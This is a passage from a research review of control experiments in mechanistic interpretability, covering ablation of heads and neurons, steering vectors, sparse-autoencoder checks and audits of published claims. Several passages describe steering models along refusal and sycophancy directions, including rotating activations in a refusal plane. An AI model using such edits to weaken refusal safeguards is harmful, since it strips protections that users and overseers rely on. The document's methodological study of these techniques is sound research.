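Those subsets all come from one selected set. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, compared two sets chosen by different rules in Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model. Mamba-2 carries a compressed memory forward from token to token, and a gate in each head sets how strongly the current token changes that memory. Many gates open unusually wide at boundaries, such as the marker that begins a text. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

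The first rule picks heads whose gates respond to the start marker but not to line breaks or other boundaries. The second picks the heads with the highest gate activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each rule picked 254 heads, about 5% of the total. The two sets had 13 heads in common, about as many as two random sets of this size would share.

Zeroing the heads chosen by the first rule increased the model's loss on the first eight tokens of a text by 1.70 nats more than zeroing random heads did, averaged over 30 draws. For the second rule, the difference was 2.40 nats. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the differences were 0.81 nats for the first rule and 3.22 for the second. On this evidence, the heads chosen by the first rule are not the only ones that matter.

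The 13 shared heads might explain both effects, so Jiang and Zhang also zeroed the shared heads and the rest of each set separately. The table shows the extra loss in nats compared with random sets of the same size.

| Model and prediction | Shared heads | Rest of first set | Rest of second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, start of text | +1.26 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | +3.40 | +6.58 | +1.68 |
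| 1.3B, start of text | +1.02 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | +1.21 | −1.29 | +3.53 |

In every row, zeroing the shared heads does more harm than zeroing random heads, and so does zeroing the rest of at least one set. The shared heads therefore don't explain everything. But zeroing the rest of either set does more harm than zeroing random heads in only one row, the one for line breaks in the larger model. At the start of a text in that model, the second set's effect seems to come mostly from the 13 shared heads, since zeroing its other 241 does no more harm than zeroing random ones. So the evidence that both sets matter apart from their shared heads is more limited than the small overlap suggests.

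Jiang and Zhang ran a test on the older Mamba-1 in which they edited channels, which are units smaller than heads. Their results show how a random control can fail to rule out an alternative explanation. The 2.8-billion-parameter model found a fact planted in a long text in all 30 trials. Removing the selected channels reduced the number of successful trials to zero, while removing one random set of the same size left it at 30. But removing the other channels with the strongest gate signals in the same layers also reduced it to zero.

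Searching for alternatives directly is more effective than relying on random draws to find them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections between components that can complete sentences like the "Mary and John" example when every other connection is zeroed. Their search penalised overlap with sets already found. It produced two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both 100% accurate and shared only 96 connections.

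Either set is enough by itself, but they are not simply backups for each other. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second set remained. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both, or the rest of the model may interfere once the first set is gone.

### What beating random draws leaves open

A random set of 254 heads in the larger Mamba-2 model would include only about 13 heads from any other particular set of 254. If an alternative set works only when most of its members act together, hardly any random draw will reveal it, however many the researcher makes. Cavus and colleagues' correlated neurons are another example of this limitation. Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set by a different method and zeroing the parts that the two sets don't share. This test can disprove a claim that the first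 set is unique, but failing to find an alternative doesn't prove the claim.

For small sets, researchers can test every subset. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as which language people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have on the first step alone, where the answer is "Spain". This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while the same edit to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected set. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only narrowly preferred the right answer before the edit, but in only 4 of the other 13, so whether a set looks unique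 depends partly on how easily the answer changes.

Having a larger effect than random neurons also doesn't show that the selected neurons carry information about the question. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B while it answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model seems to need a roughly constant signal from these neurons, whichever city the question is about.

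## Steering vectors matched on size and on disruption

A researcher can also add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, directly to the residual stream while the model runs. It can have any direction and length, so it is easy to build a random control of exactly the same length. This is probably why matched-magnitude controls are more developed for steering vectors than for heads and neurons.

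### Scaling factors and added vectors

Rescaling a component by α adds (α − 1)c to the residual stream, where c is the component's output. This amounts to steering along that output, which changes from prompt to prompt.

In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling factors with steering vectors by training both on the same objective. The objective rewards an edit that makes the model prefer the right answer when applied forwards and the wrong answer when applied in reverse. It penalises collateral change and large adjustments, and the second penalty pushes most adjustments towards zero. In GPT-2 small, the two were about equally good at changing the answer without collateral change.

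In one comparison, steering vectors flipped answers more reliably than scaling factors on prompts that contradict a fact about a capital city. The comparison used how far the model's preference fell short of flipping, summed over both directions. On new examples, the average shortfall was 0.12 logits for vectors and 1.57 for scaling factors. With a new template, the two were closer, at 2.16 for vectors and 2.66 for scaling factors.

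Stoehr and colleagues fitted the vectors to the same prompt five times and got different directions each time, so a vector that works well is not necessarily the only one that does.

### Three controls at 109 settings

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects pairs of answers, one that displays a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the difference between the residual streams they produce:

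v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

Raj built such vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each vector, Raj chose a layer and then the strengths that had the most effect within three limits on the loss of benchmark accuracy. This gave 109 combinations of vector and strength. On held-out questions with two possible answers, steering moved the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction.

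At each of the 109 settings, Raj also tested 20 control vectors of each of these kinds:

- **Equal length:** a random direction with the same norm as the learned vector.
- **Shuffled labels:** the same recipe, but a coin flip decides whether to swap h⁺ and h⁻ in each pair. Raj then rescaled the result to the original norm.
- **Equal disruption:** a random direction with its strength adjusted until it changed the output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did.

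The last control needs a measure of how much an edit changes the output. Raj used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the unedited model gives token t the probability p(t) and the edited model gives it q(t), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. Moving two tokens from 50% each to 70% and 30% gives 0.087 nats. Raj averaged the divergence over 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, and accepted a random direction once it came within 10% of the learned vector's value. This succeeded in 94.7% of attempts.

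The table pools Raj's results for the four models.

| Control | Average shift from control vectors | Settings where the learned vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Equal disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72%) |

Raj concludes that the effects depend on the learned directions and not just on the size of the vectors. The control vectors' near-zero averages are weak evidence for this, because each control vector was equally likely to point the opposite way, so large shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

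The last column is more informative because it depends on how far the controls spread. Random directions of equal length almost never did as well as the learned vector. They did so more often after Raj matched them on disruption, probably because a random direction usually disturbs the output less than a learned vector of the same length, so it has to be made longer to disturb the output equally. The shuffled-label controls were even harder to beat. In Llama 3.1, the learned vector cleared the shuffled-label threshold at only 17 of 32 settings.

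With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two highest scores, so an ordinary control vector would score above it 5 to 10% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these shares as descriptive. The 109 settings also come from only 28 vectors at various strengths, so they are far from independent.

### What shuffling the labels leaves behind

If all 100 pairs of answers give the same difference, d, then averaging 100 copies of d with random signs gives a vector that still points along d or −d but is typically about a tenth as long. Rescaling it to the original length turns it back into d or −d. About half of the "shuffled" controls would then be identical to the learned vector, so the learned vector could not outperform them.

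Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is smaller. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this overlap for a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, as the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It compared the learned vector with 320 controls of each kind, after adjusting every vector's strength until its divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The learned vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits.

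| Control | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the activations' eight main directions of variation | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The four shuffled vectors that beat the learned one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same vector. The resulting rank p-value was 5/321, or 0.016, which missed the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, and they counted the result as a failure. They think the overlap limits what the test can distinguish but doesn't make it invalid. They recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no extra model runs. Similar overlap may explain some of the 30 settings at which Raj's vectors fell short.

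Vectors only loosely aligned with the learned one also worked well. Across all the controls, those with a cosine near 0.3 to the learned vector had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Random draws hardly ever include such vectors, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the learned vector. The learned vector can therefore have a larger effect than all 320 random vectors even if many other vectors work nearly as well.

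### Random directions that are not inert

The random directions in Luo and colleagues' experiment moved the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the learned vector's effect. Opposite directions were equally likely, so their effects should have cancelled out if only direction mattered. They didn't, so disturbing this model in almost any way seems to make it look somewhat less sycophantic. Disturbance can't account for the whole effect, though, because reversing the learned vector moved the score the other way, by −3.90.

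Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in story writing in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained a classifier to predict from the residual stream whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, and used its weights as a steering vector in OLMo-3.1-32B. They generated 100 stories per condition. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of such events at the two highest steering strengths.

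| Vector added | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| One random direction of equal length | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction had about a quarter of the effect of steering away from social events, and both of its 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The learned direction still had a clearly larger effect, whether steering towards or away from social events. But subtracting the random result makes steering towards them look stronger (+23.7 at strength 16) and steering away look weaker (−17.8). Another random direction might have moved the share upwards and reversed this adjustment. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

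Random directions may also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studies function vectors, which are closely related to amplified heads. A researcher builds a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, then adds it to the model's activations on a prompt whose examples are scrambled. The paper compares the effect of adding this vector with the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the same layer and every later layer.

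In Llama, the function vector for translating English into Spanish produced 82% of this reference effect, and no other direction of equal length produced more than 9%. In Qwen, the vector for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense produced 54%, compared with 18% for a random direction. But three non-random comparison directions of the same length produced 61 to 67%. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

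The vectors were also 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct prompts. When scaled down to that length, they had very little effect.

### Equal length, unequal disruption

Two edits of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the whole residual stream vector h by a distance δ in two ways. They either rescaled it by a factor of 1 ± δ/‖h‖ or rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. They did this in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where ‖h‖ is typically 15 to 25.

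| Measure | δ | Changing the length | Changing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss, in nats | 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| Rise in loss, in nats | 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| Drop in accuracy on subject–verb agreement, in percentage points | 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 |

At the smallest distance, rotation raised the loss about 43 times as much as a change of length. Changing the length, however, disrupted subject–verb agreement more than rotation did. A control matched on one kind of disruption can therefore be badly mismatched on another, so it matters which outputs the researcher uses for matching.

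The relative effect of the two edits also varies between models. In TinyLlama, which normalises the stream differently, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation causes this, but the models differ in other ways too.

Matching on length is also the wrong control when the edit is a rotation. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) control refusal by rotating activations within a plane that contains a refusal direction. As a check, they rotated activations within a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models and made the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, erratic and often incoherent.

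The null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Rotation preserves an activation's length, but the distance it moves the activation depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane of rotation. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random plane typically contains about √(2/3,584), or 2.4%, of an activation's length. Even a half turn would move the activation by only about 5% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains a larger share, in which case the random rotations moved activations much less than rotations in the refusal plane did.

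Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found another reason to distrust matching on length. They built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Steering strongly favoured the intended answers, even after they subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. They then reassigned the letters so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo. The vectors still pushed towards the old letters (+3.07 on their log-likelihood measure) and slightly away from the intended meaning (−0.97).

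A part of the vector containing 15.4% of its squared length kept 96.3% of this letter effect. The remaining 85% contributed little, but all of it counts towards the norm that a control has to match. The comparison with random vectors also didn't show what the steering vectors controlled. On a different dataset of social judgements, the steering vectors mostly followed the meaning.

### Matching a rescaled head on disruption

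The same idea would work for heads, with the scaling factor in place of the vector's strength:

1. Collect prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, rescale the selected head by α, and measure the average divergence D on those prompts.
2. For each control head, adjust its factor α_k, staying on the same side of 1, until its average divergence is within about 10% of D.
3. Fix every α_k before looking at the target task.
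4. Apply all the edits to the target task and rank the selected head among the controls.

Luo and colleagues' search for each vector's strength likewise uses only neutral prompts, so the researcher can't tune a control to do badly on the target. For small edits, their approximation for steering vectors carries over to a head with output c:

D ≈ ½ (α − 1)² cᵀFc,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's output is to a push in each direction. Divergence therefore grows with the square of α − 1. If doubling the selected head gives D = 0.04 and doubling a control head gives 0.01, the control's α_k − 1 has to be about twice as large, so the search can start at α_k = 3. For a set of heads, the researcher could adjust one factor shared by the whole set, which would also allow for outputs that reinforce or cancel one another.

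Matching a zeroed head will sometimes require reversing the control head, as it does when matching on norm. Some heads may not reach the target divergence at any reasonable factor. Raj's matching failed for 18% of the random directions in Mistral, and similar failures among heads would leave unusually influential heads as the controls. The researcher should report how many heads could not be matched.

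A more serious difficulty is that a head's output varies between prompts. A head that copies repeated names may write almost nothing on prompts without repetition. Its divergence would then be tiny, the controls matched to it would hardly change, and the selected head would easily outperform them on the target task. The unrelated prompts therefore need to activate the head without testing the behaviour. For the cultural heads, they could mention the same identities and items but ask about something else, such as the date of the festival. A second control, matched on output norm measured on the target prompts, would also be sensible.

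None of the studies of heads and neurons described above matched its controls on disruption, although other studies may have. Stoehr and colleagues came closest by penalising divergence while learning their scaling factors, but they didn't allow randomly chosen components the same amount of divergence.

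## What audits of published claims say about how often effects survive

The experiments described so far each test one claim or a few, so they don't show how often such claims survive in general. Nobody appears to have taken a large sample of published claims about selected heads or neurons, rerun each edit with matched controls, and counted how many hold up. The nearest evidence comes from audits and sanity checks published in 2026, most of which count something other than how many claims survive.

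### Claims worded more strongly than their evidence

The largest audit, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each claim twice under human oversight, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts.

| Level | Typical method | Typical wording |
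|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training a classifier on activations | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2 | Removing or replacing a component's output | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3 | Showing that no alternative produces the behaviour | "encodes", "performs", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims that could be rated on both wording and method, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44 to 63%) were worded at a higher level than their method. Typically, the experiment replaced the outputs of some heads, and the paper then stated that those heads "perform" the task.

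Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models rate the same claims from one fixed prompt. The share rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, with three models below half and four above. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 42% as overstated, 12 points lower than before. All seven models agreed on whether a claim was overstated in 48% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for the method ratings and 0.56 for the wording ratings. Only the method ratings met the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. The models may also share biases from their training data, and the 50 papers were not a random sample.

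Even if done perfectly, this audit would not measure how often effects survive, because its scale doesn't depend on random controls. A paper that says its heads "perform" copying counts as overstated even if those heads beat 1,000 matched random sets, while a paper that removes five heads without a control and says this "degrades performance" does not. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading their figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and mention one paper with overstated wording whose results several groups have replicated. They also looked for replications of each claim, but they don't report a replication rate, which would be closer to a survival rate.

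### Missing assumptions and missing controls

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. One is that removing a head doesn't activate a backup. One coder read ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them.

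Two coders then rated 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked only from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could easily have missed one. Their agreement on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance). A missing section also doesn't mean that a control failed, because a paper can test an assumption without listing it.

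Two audits in neighbouring fields counted how many claims had controls. *The novelty exposed* (2026) randomly sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that 19 of their 73 claims (26%) rested on a controlled comparison. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 18 claims, from research on learning from data tables, that some piece of semantic information improves predictions. One had an adequate control, 11 did not, and six were reported in too little detail to tell. These rates may not apply to claims about heads and neurons, and an effect reported without a control might well survive if one were run.

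### A pass rate for features

The closest thing to a survival rate is for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Removing a feature means subtracting its vector, much like setting α = 0 for a neuron.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used four autoencoders trained on small Pythia models. It linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and kept the 600 strongest links. It then tested whether removing the feature raised the model's loss significantly more on that token than on other tokens (a specificity contrast). There was enough data to test 405 features.

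Of these, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly. The links were clearly real as a group, though more than half failed individually. The test may have missed some real effects. In two of the four autoencoders, it detected 90% of the directions built to affect a given token, but in the other two these directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's miss rate there is unknown. In a different test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

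Although the study examined features of small models rather than published claims, it chose its candidates by a fixed rule and counted the failures, which the published literature on heads and neurons doesn't do.

Adjusting for size can also reveal an effect that the raw comparison misses. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compared an autoencoder's rarest features with matched features from a partly random one. Removing the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of removing the controls, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of vector length, and both differences were significant. Noël also checked five published papers on removing single features. None mentioned this adjustment, though some may have made it without reporting it.

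### When the random version does as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that a partly random baseline autoencoder matched a fully trained one on one of their tests, causal editing, scoring 0.73 to the trained one's 0.72. The test copies feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

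It matters a great deal how random the partly random version was. Each of its feature vectors started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that direction. This still allows a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one, so training could turn these vectors a long way towards useful directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits.

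| Autoencoder | Minimum cosine with random start | Possible cosine with a perpendicular direction | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | 1 | 0.720 |
| Partly random | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| Partly random | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| Partly random | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| Random, fixed vectors | 1 | 0 | 0.562 |

Scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between repeated training runs, so only the last row is clearly lower. Across two models and two types of autoencoder, fully trained autoencoders never scored significantly better than the 0.80 version in six comparisons, but they beat versions with a fully fixed random part in 20 of 24. The score therefore usually separates trained autoencoders from the more random ones, but it can't separate them from ones that could still learn a good deal.

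The scores also have a high floor. In Llama-3-8B, one random version of the autoencoder explained none of the variation in the activations but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The ratio of the two scores, 92%, therefore overstates how well the random version worked.

### Is the effect reliable enough to retest?

A retest can fail because the original claim was wrong or because the measurement was too noisy. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) check for noise first. Their edit removes the part of a head's output that points along the current token's value vector, which is the information the head reads from that token. They measure how much this changes the loss for each head on two separate sets of texts, then compute the rank correlation between the results. They call this correlation split-half reliability, and treat 0.6 or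 more as reliable and anything below 0.3 as too noisy to interpret.

| Model | Heads | Texts in each half | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 64 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 64 | 0.419 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 64 | 0.531 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 32 | 0.666 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.632 |

At a reliability of 0.419, many of the heads with the largest measured effects rank that high partly by chance, and their effects will shrink on new texts even if the experiment has no other flaw. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard estimate of how reliability grows with the length of a test, implies that reaching 0.8 on Pythia-160M would take about 5.5 times as many texts. Reliability also depends on the edit and the task, and it was close to perfect when Huang removed whole heads on the copying task.

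Basavaraj and Kumar also trained small models from scratch with a learned version of the edit, using eight random seeds. Removing the own-value direction lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats, while removing a fixed random direction raised it by 0.0011, which was not significant. A direct comparison favoured removing the own-value direction (p = 0.0018). They preregistered the random-direction test and disclosed that they had planned to use twelve seeds, not eight.

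The random direction was not a norm-matched control, as they acknowledge. In the pretrained GPT-2, a head's output has an average cosine of 0.48 with its own value vector. A random direction in a 64-dimensional head typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the output, so removing that direction changes the output much less.

### Why counting published successes would mislead

Suppose researchers test 100 selected sets against random controls and 40 pass. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the literature will contain 36 successes and 12 failures, and a reader will conclude that 75% of effects survive.

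These publication rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown because failures are rarely reported. Noël is unusual in disclosing five claims withdrawn during the project. Each had been significant, had replicated across subsets of the data and had come with an explanation. The effects disappeared when the number of text sequences rose from 96 to 384.

Reports sometimes include a failed control without changing their conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes automated checks of interpretability studies carried out by AI agents. In one of these studies, the report called certain components important even though removing them had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones.

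Researchers also choose their own controls, and weak ones are easier to beat. Raj's steering vectors, for example, passed much more often against random directions than against shuffled labels. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a direction in Llama clearly beat a matched random direction, but controls with shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of one of its effects. Counting all these comparisons as "beat random" will mostly reflect which controls researchers used. Averaging the effect sizes doesn't make sense either, because one study zeroes heads and reports percentage points while another reverses them and reports nats.

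Retests may be biased in the other direction, because people tend to retest claims that are surprising or that they already doubt, and a null result on such a claim is worth publishing. The claim about hallucination neurons attracted several retests within a year, probably more because it was striking than because it was typical.

### What a survival study would look like

The sample should come from a complete list of papers, over a set period, that claim a behaviour depends on selected heads or neurons. Drawing papers at random within each year, as *The novelty exposed* did, would keep the researcher's preferences out of the selection. Testing one main claim per paper would be best, because a few papers can otherwise dominate. In that audit, a single report made 9 of the 27 claims from 2025, and none of the nine was controlled. Two people should identify the claims independently, because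 the audit's two coders listed 51 claims in common and 53 that only one of them noticed. With 100 papers and a survival rate near half, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

The researchers would fix the tests and pass marks before running anything. For each claim they would:

1. repeat the original edit at the original α on held-out data, after checking that the code changes the intended component;
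2. measure split-half reliability and confirm that some edit of that kind can move the outcome;
3. rank the selected set among at least 200 layer-matched random sets, then among sets matched on output length or on disruption;
4. compute the specificity contrast, for selected and random sets alike, with an off-target task that the model can do.

The neuron checks proposed by Cavus and colleagues and the reporting rules of Kadir and Sonntag would fill in some details. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general framework for evaluating such claims. Steps 3 and 4 need separate pass rates because they test different claims. Claims that can't be tested, because the effect is too noisy or the description too vague, should get a third verdict. Leaving these claims out would probably make the survival rate look too high.

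The pass rate itself needs correcting, because some false claims will pass and some true ones will fail. The researchers could estimate both error rates by mixing in random sets disguised as selected ones, along with sets already known to matter. If a share f of the disguised sets pass and a share d of the known ones do, then

share of claims that are true ≈ (pass rate − f) / (d − f).

With f = 5%, d = 80% and a pass rate of 50%, the estimate is 60%. If the known sets are easier to detect than ordinary claims, d will be too high and the estimate too low.

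Retesting published claims is becoming easier. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that reproduced experiments from 16 recent interpretability papers and was graded on whether it kept training and test data separate and used appropriate controls. The grades don't assess the papers' claims, but a similar system could run the edits and random draws for a much larger sample. Authors can also make retests easier by releasing more data. Huang published every head's effect on each half of the examples, so anyone can use those effects to build new control sets without running the model again.
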